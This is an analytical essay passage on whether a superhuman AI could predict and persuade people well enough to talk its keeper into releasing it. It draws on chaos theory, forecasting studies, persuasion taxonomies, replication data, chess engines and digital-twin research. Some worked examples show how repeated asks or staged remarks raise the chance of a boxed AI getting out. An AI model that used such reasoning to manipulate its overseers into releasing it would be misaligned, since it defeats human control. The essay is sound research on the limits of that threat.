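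The argument from chaos is weakest in its step from neurons to behaviour, because behaviour can be predictable even when neural firing is not. An accountant's neurons may never fire in the same pattern twice, but he will answer "fifty-six" every time someone asks him for seven times eight. AI Impacts accepts that people can predict some human behaviour long in advance, and that the processes behind it are presumably not chaotic. Nobody has shown whether an operator's decision to release a machine would be predictable in this way or chaotic. If he is firmly against it, small disturbances in his brain probably make no difference. They could matter if he is close to undecided, but by then the persuader has already done most of the work.

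### Steering without a long forecast

The most common reply is that a persuader doesn't need to predict very far ahead. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader returns to the pinball example. An expert player cannot calculate where the ball will be in ten bounces, but he can keep it within reach of his flippers. People deal with weather in a similar way, by preparing for whatever comes. Another reader argues that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, since a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later.

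This reply works better against some plans than others. AI Impacts describes a story in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes a programmer's tone of voice in his next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless, because the AI has to foresee every link at the start and cannot correct anything on the way. In a conversation, the AI receives a reply every minute or so and can change course. Likewise, the friend who makes casual remarks about a holiday for a month can choose each one after seeing how the last went down, so he doesn't have to predict every reaction on the first day.

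Steering has limits too. AI Impacts points out that corrections have to arrive before the errors grow too large. Complete control of a brain would take more than one input per second, some of them microscopic and inside the skull. No persuader has such access, but changing one decision doesn't require it. Several readers in the LessWrong discussion raise a more practical limit, which is that steering a chaotic system requires continued contact. If the persuader has to keep correcting, a few days without contact might undo his work. Other people also influence the listener, and a colleague who sees him every day may notice a change and push back sooner than a much cleverer machine could respond.

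Unpredictability can even help a persuader who can try more than once. Suppose a machine's keeper has varying moods that give him a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to let it out on any given day. A forecast that he will refuse tomorrow is 95 per cent reliable, and perhaps no one could improve on it. But if the days are independent, a machine that asks on twenty of them has a 64 per cent chance of getting out, without knowing anything about his moods. Real refusals are probably not independent, since a man who has said no nineteen times may have become more set in his answer. Still, the example shows that people can be hard to predict without necessarily being hard to influence.

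### What it costs to look further ahead

Noise limits prediction even in systems that aren't chaotic. Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, accepts that errors accumulate over time and that, for many kinds of forecast, predicting further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. If each extra month doubled the data required, forecasting a year ahead would take about two thousand times as much data as forecasting a month ahead. A moderately better mind could then predict only slightly further ahead than we can.

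Sotala answers that the existence of a limit on prediction does not show that we are near it. He cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. They did this in a few hours a day, and Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. He also cites research suggesting that people's mental simulations usually include only about three causes and six steps. A machine could keep track of many more, though he says it is unclear how much accuracy this would add.

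The superforecasters' success shows that ordinary forecasters were far below the limit of what can be predicted. But superforecasters are human, so their success doesn't show how far that limit is above the best humans, which is what matters for the claim about a transhuman mind. They also forecast public events, which anyone can read about in the news, but there is no such source for what a particular operator is thinking.

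### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict individual people's lives from detailed data about them (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). It used a survey that followed children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), interviewers visited more than 4,200 families six times. Hundreds of researchers received the data from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. Two were the child's school grades and "grit", meaning perseverance. The others concerned the household, such as eviction and material hardship.

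The organisers measured success by *R*², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average for every family:

*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the model)/(squared errors of guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. Out of 160 submitted models, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best models were only modestly better than a simple regression on four variables an expert had picked. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the predictions bunched around the average, so the models hardly distinguished one family from another.

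Because six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes were whether the child's parents were married to each other, at 0.63, and physical traits such as height. For the median outcome, the complex models beat a regression on a single variable by only 0.01.

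These results show how little a standard method can predict from a questionnaire six years in advance, but better data or methods might predict more. Cantrell and colleagues used only half of the families (2,121) and only established techniques, and they say that newer techniques might improve the predictions. The survey also omits much that a family friend would know.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a ceiling on predictability. In the study, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within the next three years. They worked with a detailed survey of about 1,400 people whose outcomes were known, and some also used government registers covering the whole population of that age, nearly six million people. The study used the F1 score,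 which is high only if a model finds most of the people who had a child and raises few false alarms. The best survey model scored 0.76. It found 66 per cent of the people who had a child, and 91 per cent of those it picked out did have one. The best register model scored 0.59.

To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose intentions never changed and who always acted on them, so the only uncertainty came from chance in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. A model given each simulated person's age, partnership and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a population like the survey's, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. Chance in reproduction therefore explains only part of the shortfall. But the true ceiling is probably lower, because the simulation leaves out the luck that affects people's jobs, health and relationships.

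Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people what they intended. A model using only the answers about wanting children scored 0.64, against 0.25 for one using facts such as age, education and whether the person had a partner. In the notation used earlier, the model using only intentions is the baseline, *b* = 0.64, and the best model is *m* = 0.76. The best model covered between 40 and 55 per cent of the distance from the baseline to the estimated ceiling. This figure is rough, since the test included only 395 people, but it suggests that a better predictor could still improve on the best model's score.

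It is less clear what kind of improvement would help. On the register data, a language model and another neural network built for life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below the older method that won. Data on more people would help little, since the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. The five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child. This suggests that the records lacked some relevant facts, though the contest took place in 2024 and a current language model might find more in them.

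### Correcting for unreliable behaviour

Most of what a persuader wants to predict is less stable than an event like a birth, which is easy to record accurately. Someone who rates his trust in a machine at five out of seven on Monday may rate it at four on Thursday, even though nothing has happened in between. Some of the error in a prediction can therefore come from the person's inconsistency rather than from the predictor.

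Psychologists measure the same people twice to separate stable differences between them from variation between occasions. They model a person's answer as *x* = *s* + *e*, where *s* is the stable part and *e* is a disturbance that differs from one occasion to the next. The reliability, *r*, is the share of the variance in answers that comes from *s*. If the disturbances are independent, *r* equals the correlation between the two sets of answers. Even predictions based on everyone's exact *s* would have a correlation of only √*r* with one day's answers.

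Suppose the retest reliability is 0.64. Then 64 per cent of the variance is stable, and a perfect predictor of the stable part would reach a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8. A real predictor with a correlation of 0.4 explains 0.4² = 16 per cent of the total variance, which is a quarter of the stable variance. Its corrected correlation is its actual correlation divided by the highest possible one, or 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Researchers who test language models as models of people report scores with the same kind of correction.

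Averaging several occasions raises the ceiling, because some of the disturbances cancel out. With a reliability of 0.64 for one day, the average of five days has a reliability of

5 × 0.64/(1 + 4 × 0.64) ≈ 0.90,

and a perfect predictor of the stable part would correlate with it at about 0.95. Cantrell and colleagues found a modest effect of this sort. Scales that combined several survey answers had a median *R*² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. It is easier to predict that a teenager will get good grades in general than that she will get an A in mathematics.

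The correction can mislead in both directions. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The method also treats everything that changed between the two occasions as noise, even if an observer could have known about it. A man who slept badly may be more irritable than usual, and someone who sees him yawning can take that into account and exceed the supposed ceiling of 0.8. The correction is therefore appropriate for a predictor that has only a file on the person. A persuader in conversation also learns about passing moods, which may be what he needs to choose his moment.

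### Routines, crowds and the next reply

People look far more predictable over hours than over years. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of mobile-phone records from 50,000 people and asked how well any method could predict a person's next location from his past ones. They measured how much uncertainty remained about each person's whereabouts once his earlier movements were known. For a typical person it was about 0.8 bits, less than the uncertainty of a coin toss between two places. They then used a result from information theory, Fano's inequality, to turn this into a ceiling. If *N* is the number of places someone visits and *S* is the remaining uncertainty in bits, the highest possible accuracy *Π* satisfies

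*S* = −*Π* log₂ *Π* − (1 − *Π*) log₂(1 − *Π*) + (1 − *Π*) log₂(*N* − 1).

For a person with 75 places and 0.8 bits of uncertainty, *Π* is 0.93, which is also the average ceiling that Song and colleagues found. Even the best method would therefore be wrong about 7 per cent of the time.

Much of this predictability is habit. If a person sleeps at home for eight hours, anyone who knows his address could predict where he is for each of those hours. Like success in everyday coordination, a high score on such predictions is weak evidence that the decisions a persuader wants to change are predictable.

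Crowds are easier to predict than individuals because chance differences between people tend to cancel out. Imagine that each of 10,000 people independently has a 30 per cent chance of accepting an offer, and that nobody can tell in advance who will. The best guess about any one of them is "no", which is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but the share who accept will almost certainly fall between 29 and 31 per cent. Heninger and Johnson draw the same distinction for simple chaotic systems, whose average behaviour may be predictable even when their exact course is not. This helps a political campaign, which needs a majority and doesn't care who is in it, but it doesn't help with predicting a single keeper. The advantage shrinks when people copy one another, as in a panic, because their differences then cancel out less. AI Impacts cites evidence of chaos in traffic, and notes that if someone found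 a pattern in financial markets, traders would exploit it until it disappeared.

The time horizon may also affect how much intelligence helps. AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that superior intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is still possible. Their evidence is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work has longer horizons. This is weak support, since voters and company boards may value charm more than test scores. AI Impacts accepts that the benefit of extra intelligence declines as prediction gets harder, but doubts that it falls close to zero. If Barak and Edelman are right, a moderately superhuman machine would have a larger advantage over people in the next few minutes of a conversation than in a plan lasting years.

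The studies of families and births covered three to six years, and Cantrell and colleagues think accuracy probably falls as the horizon lengthens, but say the rate is unknown. The studies' low scores are therefore good evidence that a machine couldn't predict someone's life a decade ahead, but weak evidence that it couldn't predict their next reply. The limit on how accurately a reply can be predicted is also harder to measure, because researchers would need to repeat the same conversation several times with the same person, who would remember the earlier ones. They can show that the limit is at least as high as the accuracy of the best predictor they have tested, but they can only guess how much higher it is.

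## What a complete catalogue of human psychology would have to contain

The third premise behind the claim is that the knowledge needed to steer people is finite, and that a mind not far above the human level could learn it. Defenders of this premise compare the persuader to a chess player. Chess has only six kinds of piece, and most children can learn how they move in an afternoon. But a child who has just learned the rules will still lose to almost any regular player, because knowing the rules isn't enough to choose good moves. She also has to search, working out what could follow each move, and evaluate, judging who stands better in positions too complicated to play out to the end.

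A chess player who doesn't know all the rules can't make up for it by thinking longer, because he is analysing a different game. If he never learned that queens move diagonally, he will keep losing pieces to attacks he did not expect. The damage depends on which rule he is missing. A player who has never heard of en passant, a rare kind of pawn capture, might lose one game a year because of it.

Someone can also know a move and be unable to make it. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost of this by imagining DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero without its queen. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who leads by *D* points can expect to score

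1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. The post puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 points, a grandmaster at 2,500 and the value of one pawn at 200. Losing the queen would bring AlphaZero down to about 1,500, so the grandmaster would lead by 1,000 points and score more than 99 per cent. This is arithmetic and not the result of a match, and a program that set traps for human opponents might do better. A machine that can only send text has a similar handicap. It may know that a shared meal wins trust, but it cannot share one.

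### Pieces, moves and rules

In this comparison, the pieces are whatever in the listener affects his response, such as his needs, traits, biases, emotions and relationships. The moves are what the persuader can do, such as make a request, give an argument, frame a choice or offer an incentive. The rules give the effect of each move on a listener in a given state. If *s* is his present state and *a* is a move, the rules are the probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that he will end up in each possible new state *s*′. The persuader's best chance of success within *k* moves is then

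*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where *V* is 1 once the listener has agreed, and 0 if the moves run out before he does. A complete catalogue would supply the states, the moves and *P*. Search is the work of calculating *V* from them.

Suppose a listener is wary, and each direct request has a 10 per cent chance of success. A persuader with two turns who asks twice will succeed 19 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a friendly remark has an even chance of putting the listener at ease, and that a request then works 40 per cent of the time. A remark followed by a request succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25 per cent of the time. A persuader who didn't know about the remark would have a success rate six percentage points lower, however well he planned. But if the remark put only one listener in five at ease, the same plan would succeed 16 per cent of the time,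 so a persuader who relied on an exaggerated account of the technique would do worse than one who had never heard of it.

Conversation also differs from chess in ways that make the persuader's task harder. A persuader has to infer what state the listener is in from the listener's replies and can only estimate the effect of his own words, whereas a chess player sees the whole board and knows exactly how each move will change it. A chess player must also move when his turn comes, even if every move harms him, while a keeper can repeat his refusal for as long as he likes. Techniques also lose some of their effect once people recognize them, as when a customer learns that "only two left" is a sales trick. A complete catalogue would therefore have to describe how people behave once they know what is in it.

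### Existing lists

Psychologists have not agreed on what the catalogue should contain. Paul Ekman's early work made six basic emotions famous, but Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion*, found 27 in people's reactions to short videos. The most widely used model of personality has five broad traits, which describe how people differ on average but not what a person wants at a given moment. Some facts also apply to only one person. A general list can include siblings, but not the fact that this operator has not spoken to his sister since their father's funeral. The persuader therefore also needs information about the listener. He can get some of it by asking questions, which helped the couples studied by Eyal and colleagues far more than imagination did.

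Lists of persuasive moves are more developed. The best known comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* (1984) groups the methods of salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers under six principles: reciprocation, consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. He later added a seventh, unity, or shared identity. These principles are broad. A persuader can't tell just from knowing that people tend to return favours whether a particular listener will see a particular favour as a bribe.

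Michie, Richardson and colleagues (2013) made a much more detailed list in *The Behavior Change Technique Taxonomy (v1) of 93 Hierarchically Clustered Techniques*. They started with 124 techniques from six earlier classifications, had experts rate and sort them, and ended with 93 in 16 groups. Six researchers then used the list to label the techniques in 85 descriptions of real programmes. Only 26 techniques appeared at least five times, and the researchers agreed well on 23 of those. This shows that trained readers can recognise many of the techniques, but the exercise didn't test whether the techniques work.

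The taxonomy mostly serves programmes for people who want to change, such as smokers trying to quit. It covers goals, feedback, social support and rewards but not lying, so a manipulator's list would be longer. It also has no rules for which techniques work for which behaviours, with which people, in which settings and for how long. Michie's later Human Behaviour-Change Project tries to extract these rules from published trials, and the questions behind them come close to a definition of *P*.

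### How reliable the entries are

Much of the knowledge in such a catalogue would come from psychology experiments, and many of their results do not hold up when the experiments are repeated. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports repeats of 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had found a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 36 per cent of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were on average about half as large as in the originals. The success rate was about 50 per cent for cognitive psychology but only about 25 per cent for social psychology, which would supply most of the catalogue's entries on influence.

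Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often reply that the effect depends on circumstances. If they were right, the catalogue's entries would be true but would need many more conditions. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested this by repeating 28 findings across 125 samples in 36 countries and territories. About half of the findings replicated. Results varied little between settings, and the findings that failed mostly failed everywhere. This makes a catalogue look more feasible, since the findings that replicated seem to apply widely. But the project compared places and populations, so it could not show whether a technique works on a person when he is lonely and fails on the same person when he is busy.

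Some persuasion techniques have held up when retested. In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues found that 50 per cent of students agreed to a modest request after refusing a much larger one, compared with 17 per cent of those who heard only the modest request. Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?* and found the effect again. A catalogue entry on this technique would be useful to a persuader, though agreeing to a small favour is very different from releasing a machine.

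Even the average effect of a large class of moves can be uncertain, as the dispute over nudges shows. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by making one option the default, without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of the normal spread between people). It also found signs of publication bias, which arises because journals prefer positive results. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and estimated a corrected effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

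The correction relies on a statistical model of which results go missing, so 0.04 is an estimate. The studies also differed greatly, and Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may work. Defaults, for instance, generally work better than providing information. Still, a persuader who took each published effect at face value would make the same mistake as the man with the overrated friendly remark, and would often choose a worse plan than simply asking.

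### The cost of finishing the list

Small effects are expensive to measure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, using the conventional 5 per cent test, an experimenter needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*²

people in each group. If nudges have an average effect of 0.43, groups of about 85 are enough to detect it. If the effect is 0.04, they have to contain about 9,800. For an effect of 0.05, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, the figure is about 6,300.

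Techniques may also interact. For example, flattery might work better after a favour, or it might spoil the favour's effect. The 93 techniques form 93 × 92/2 = 4,278 pairs and 93 × 92 × 91/6 = 129,766 triples. Giving each pair its own group of 6,300 people would take about 27 million participants, and doing the same for the triples would take about 820 million. Tests this large would only show whether each combination has an effect. Testing whether a combination has more effect than its parts would take even more people.

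An experimenter could greatly reduce the number of participants by tossing a coin to decide whether to include each technique in each person's message, so that everyone contributed evidence about all the pairs at once. About 50,000 people would then be enough to detect an interaction of 0.05 in any given pair. With so many pairs, though, about 214 would appear to interact by chance alone, and a test strict enough to prevent this would need about 175,000 people. Each message would also contain about 46 techniques, and nobody could write such a message or would want to read it. With three techniques per message, each message would cover only three pairs, and the experiment would need about nine million people.

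A company with hundreds of millions of users could run an experiment of that size, but the catalogue also has to describe how the effects depend on the listener. If ten yes-or-no facts about them mattered, there would be 1,024 types of listener, and testing every pair on every type would take over nine billion people, more than are alive. A conversation is also a sequence of moves, and there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten moves in order from a list of 93. There are too few people to test all of these on, so no intelligence could do it.

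Chess players learn principles that apply to positions nobody has seen before, and a catalogue of human psychology might likewise not need to test every combination of techniques and listener. If the effects of most techniques simply add up and most listeners respond in similar ways, a catalogue of a few hundred entries might be nearly complete. But if the effects depend on the particular combination, even a superintelligence would have to guess at most of them. A more intelligent experimenter could choose better tests and might need far fewer test subjects, but nobody knows how many fewer, because that depends on how regular people's responses are.

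### Knowledge that nobody has written down

People follow many rules they cannot state. Native speakers of English say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", though few could explain why. Skill with people may be similar, and Sotala's account of expertise suggests how it could work. In this account, an expert has stored a large number of patterns through practice and feedback. Each links a familiar situation to the facts that matter in it, what will probably happen next and what to do. Experts usually compare few options, while novices compare many and often choose badly because they don't know which facts are relevant. When a situation fits no stored pattern, the expert uses the patterns he has to imagine how it arose and what various actions would do.

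Sotala's example is a fire-service lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. He explained which of his expectations the fire had violated only in a later interview. If someone had asked him the day before to list everything he knew about fires, he might well have left out the knowledge that saved his crew.

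A language model, a program that learns to predict the next words in enormous amounts of human text, might acquire similar knowledge of people. That text includes many requests, quarrels, apologies and sales pitches, often with the replies. A program that predicts the replies well must have learned some regularities in how people respond, without anyone listing them. It may learn some that no psychologist would think of. Sotala cites a study of Facebook users in which men who liked a page about being confused after waking up from naps were more likely to be heterosexual.

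Researchers could test whether such a model has this knowledge by having it predict the results of experiments run after its training, especially ones that combine techniques in new ways. If it did well only on familiar techniques, it would probably be reproducing published results. Asking it to explain the principles of persuasion would be a poor test, since the textbooks were in its training data. Researchers could also change one fact about the listener, such as whether he has already refused twice, and check whether the prediction changes by the right amount. They can look inside the model too, though its knowledge of people might be hard to interpret. According to the post about AlphaZero, DeepMind found that its network calculated many quantities that human players use, such as the balance of material, along with many others that nobody could interpret.

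A model could predict text accurately without learning how a message changes what people do, which is what a persuader most needs to know. For example, people mostly plead with partners who are already about to leave, so a model could correctly predict a break-up after pleading without learning whether pleading makes the break-up more or less likely. The probabilities in *P* describe what happens when the persuader chooses a move, but ordinary records show moves that other people chose for their own reasons. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives a message. The training text includes reports of experiments, but some of those experiments did not replicate.

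### What speed and memory would add

Sotala argues that a machine could improve on both parts of expertise by storing more patterns and by simulating more than the three or so causes that people usually consider. He describes a professor who used only three causes, inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. Less expert forecasters named only two of these causes and relied mostly on their ideology. The professor's main error was about people, since the government turned out to be more cautious about closing unproductive factories than it had promised. More calculation with his three causes would not have revealed this caution, but once he knew about it, he could add it to his next model.

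A machine might also follow several lines of thought at once. In the forecasting contest that Sotala describes, teams who shared information did better than individuals with comparable training. The contest used the Brier score, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for perfect foresight. After the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other forecasters 0.37, and working in a team improved scores by between 0.05 and 0.10. Sotala thinks a machine would gain more than a team, because its parts would not have to read the same material separately or explain themselves in writing. Ordinary organisations can also get part of this benefit.

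Speed helps less in persuasion than in chess. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself because it can reproduce the rules perfectly. Sotala points out that it cannot reproduce social interaction this way. It can rehearse a conversation only against its own model of people, and it needs outside data to check that model. If the model wrongly predicts that keepers give in to flattery, a million rehearsals will make the program better at a tactic that fails on real keepers.

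Sotala answers that the outside data already exist. Chess students improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and then looking, and a machine could do the same with recorded conversations on forums, mailing lists and video sites. Sotala first wrote this in 2016, and language models have since been trained in much the same way. The method works best for ordinary exchanges, which are widely recorded, and less well for a machine trying to talk its operator into releasing it, because few or no records of that exist.

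With so few examples, it matters how much a mind can learn from each one. Sotala thinks an AI could learn from much less data than people need, since child prodigies reach professional standards with far less practice than adults. He also cites a long study of gifted Americans. Among those in the top 1 per cent of ability, 32 per cent of the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20 per cent of the lowest quarter. But doctorates reward academic ability, and being cleverer may not help as much with detecting lies, since people differ little in that skill.

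More memory and better theory can also make a previously unlearnable subject learnable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, agree that reliable intuition requires both good feedback and stable signs that connect with outcomes. Sotala adds that whether such signs are available depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory they could use to decide what to measure. He suggests that predictions about individual people could improve in the same way. Noise would still limit such predictions, and it is possible that psychology already has most of the useful signs and that they are simply weak.

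### Two readings of chess engines

A machine that persuaded people better than any human can might use methods we already know or methods we would not recognise. Writers on AI have cited chess programs in support of both possibilities.

The post on AlphaZero argues that the program mostly plays as good humans do, but more effectively and consistently. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet arrived at openings people had played for centuries. Experts can understand most of its moves, and it found no secret shortcut. If persuasion is similar, the existing lists may already contain most of the important moves, and a machine would win by never getting tired, forgetting a detail or missing an opportunity. This would fit the claim about a moderately superhuman mind, which could then succeed without discovering anything new about psychology.

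*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story by Yudkowsky (2025), draws the opposite lesson. Mr Humman, a small-town chess player, loses to a visiting International Master but concludes that nobody can really be better than he is, because he saw the master use no idea or rule that he did not already know. He admits that the master plays faster and can manage several games at once, which anyone can see, but he lacks the skill to recognise that the master's moves are better. On this view, people who look through a list of known techniques and find nothing that would work on them have learned very little about what a better mind could do.

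The story is a parable and gives no evidence about persuasion, but it is right that AlphaZero's moves may look familiar one at a time and still form plans that no human would have found. Readers of the forum post also objected that Go programs look stranger to human experts than chess programs do. One of them suggested that a richer game leaves more room for surprises, and conversation is richer than either game. However, people have practised persuasion for much longer than chess, on every kind of audience, so they may have found most of the good techniques. But they have had much worse feedback than chess players, who always learn who won.

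The master also tries some persuasion of his own. He guesses what sort of words will work on Humman and pays him a small, truthful compliment. Humman is delighted, asks for help in becoming a professional, and proposes that they play as a team, which the master evidently did not expect. The compliment had the effect he wanted, but it also started a conversation that he had to end by asking Humman to leave the table.

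Yudkowsky's characters also argue about whether skill is a single quantity. In chess it nearly is, because if one player regularly beats a second, and the second regularly beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. That is why Elo scores work, and why "moderately better than the best human" has a clear meaning for a chess program. Persuasion may be different. A charming persuader might succeed with one keeper and fail with another who listens only to careful argument. If the ranking of the best persuaders changes from one listener to the next, a machine could be far above the human level with some people and below it with others, and no single level of intelligence would be enough to persuade everyone.

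## Testing machines as models of people

A program can score well on tests of predicting people for reasons that would not help anyone persuade them. The answers may have been in its training data, or it may describe the average person accurately but be unable to tell individuals apart. Whether machines model people better than humans do therefore depends heavily on how testers design the task.

Suppose a program learns from a survey of 1,000 people. If the testers then ask it about the same people and the same questions, it can succeed by memory alone, so they have to hold back some of the people, or at least some of each person's answers. They should also test it on situations unlike those in the training data, because hardly any records exist of some decisions, such as whether an operator should release a machine. A human comparison group has to do the same task with similar information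 to show whether the program does better or worse than people. The testers also need to know how consistently people answer, so that they can correct the score for reliability. Few studies do all of this, and most often they lack the human comparison group.

### Facebook Likes and chess moves

An early study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), did compare a machine with humans. It used 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model estimated their traits from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook, and their Facebook friends rated them on a questionnaire. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, only a spouse came close to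 the computer's accuracy.

Using questionnaire scores as the standard probably favoured the model, which had learned from many other volunteers how Likes relate to those scores. A friend may know someone well without knowing how he would answer a questionnaire. But the model also predicted outcomes such as substance use and political attitudes more accurately than people did, and some outcomes more accurately than the volunteers' ratings of themselves. The model could not hold a conversation, so its success is hard to attribute to general intelligence.

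Chess allows a cleaner test of whether intelligence is what matters, because programs have played far better than people for years. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured how often chess programs pick the move that a person played. It used positions from online games, sorted by the players' skill into nine sets of about 500,000, and left out opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with little time left. Stockfish, then the computer world champion, matched the human move 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, reached 46 per cent at best.

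McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games and predicts the next human move instead of the best one. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar skill. Maia correctly predicted between 46 and 53 per cent of moves, and each version did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Maia was better than Leela at predicting people's mistakes. When the researchers let Maia search ahead, as strong chess programs do, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

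Strength at a task and skill at modelling the people who do it are therefore different but related abilities. The weakest version of Leela matched at most 26 per cent of human moves and the strongest 46 per cent. The strongest versions of Stockfish were also the best at predicting even fairly weak players. But the gains almost stopped near the top, and two strong versions of Stockfish that differed a good deal in playing strength peaked at 40.6 and 41.1 per cent. Maia improved on this by learning to predict human moves from records of human games. If persuasion is similar, a machine could model people very well without being superhuman at anything else, or be superhuman at most things and still model people badly.

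McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared Maia with other programs, not with chess coaches, who might predict their own pupils' moves better. Maia also left room for improvement. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25 per cent improvement over it, using a method that explicitly represents how players think.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to do for psychology experiments in general what Maia did for chess. They took a language model and trained it further on people's choices in 160 tasks, such as deciding which of several gambling machines to try next. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reports that the data included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task.

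Pirolli objects that Centaur leads to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", because it predicts what people do without explaining how they think. This matters to psychologists, but a persuader may only need the predictions to be accurate. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) raises an objection that should concern a persuader more. It accepts that Centaur predicts accurately, but reports that the model's behaviour differs systematically from people's when it acts as a participant.

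A program can be good at predicting a person's next choice but bad at playing the person through a whole series of choices, because errors accumulate only in the second task. When Centaur predicts someone's next choice, it has a record of what the person really did up to that point. When it plays the participant, it has to build on its own guesses. If a model gets each choice right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a run of ten choices entirely right only 35 per cent of the time. A model like this might help a persuader choose his next remark after hearing a reply, but it would work poorly for rehearsing a long conversation in advance.

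### Digital twins

To convince a single keeper, a persuader needs a model of that keeper. A "digital twin" is a program that answers new questions as a particular person would. In the best-known project, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people and had a language model use each interview to answer as that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins' normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, was 0.83, or 0.86 when the model also had survey answers. Normalised accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers on a second occasion.

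A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so most of the apparent success required no interview. If 1 is the highest possible score, the interview closed about a third of the remaining gap, and the interview and survey together closed a little under half.

But 1 is not really the ceiling. *Synthetic Personalities* also describes Twin-2K-500, a set of survey data on 2,058 Americans, where twins scored about 0.72 before correction and 0.88 after it. These figures imply that people agreed with their own earlier answers about 82 per cent of the time. Suppose that everyone gives his usual answer 90 per cent of the time and one particular other answer 10 per cent of the time. Two of his answers will then match with probability

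0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A twin that always gave the usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time, and its normalised score would be 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. On these assumptions, a twin that is right 72 per cent of the time has a normalised score of about 0.88 but has reached 80 per cent of the highest possible accuracy.

Another choice of measure can inflate a twin's apparent accuracy much more. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) finds only a modest correlation between twins and their human counterparts, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. An earlier project reported a much higher figure, but it correlated each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. *Funhouse Mirrors* takes one question at a time and correlates the answers across people, which shows whether the twins can predict who is more likely to buy a product or vote for a candidate.

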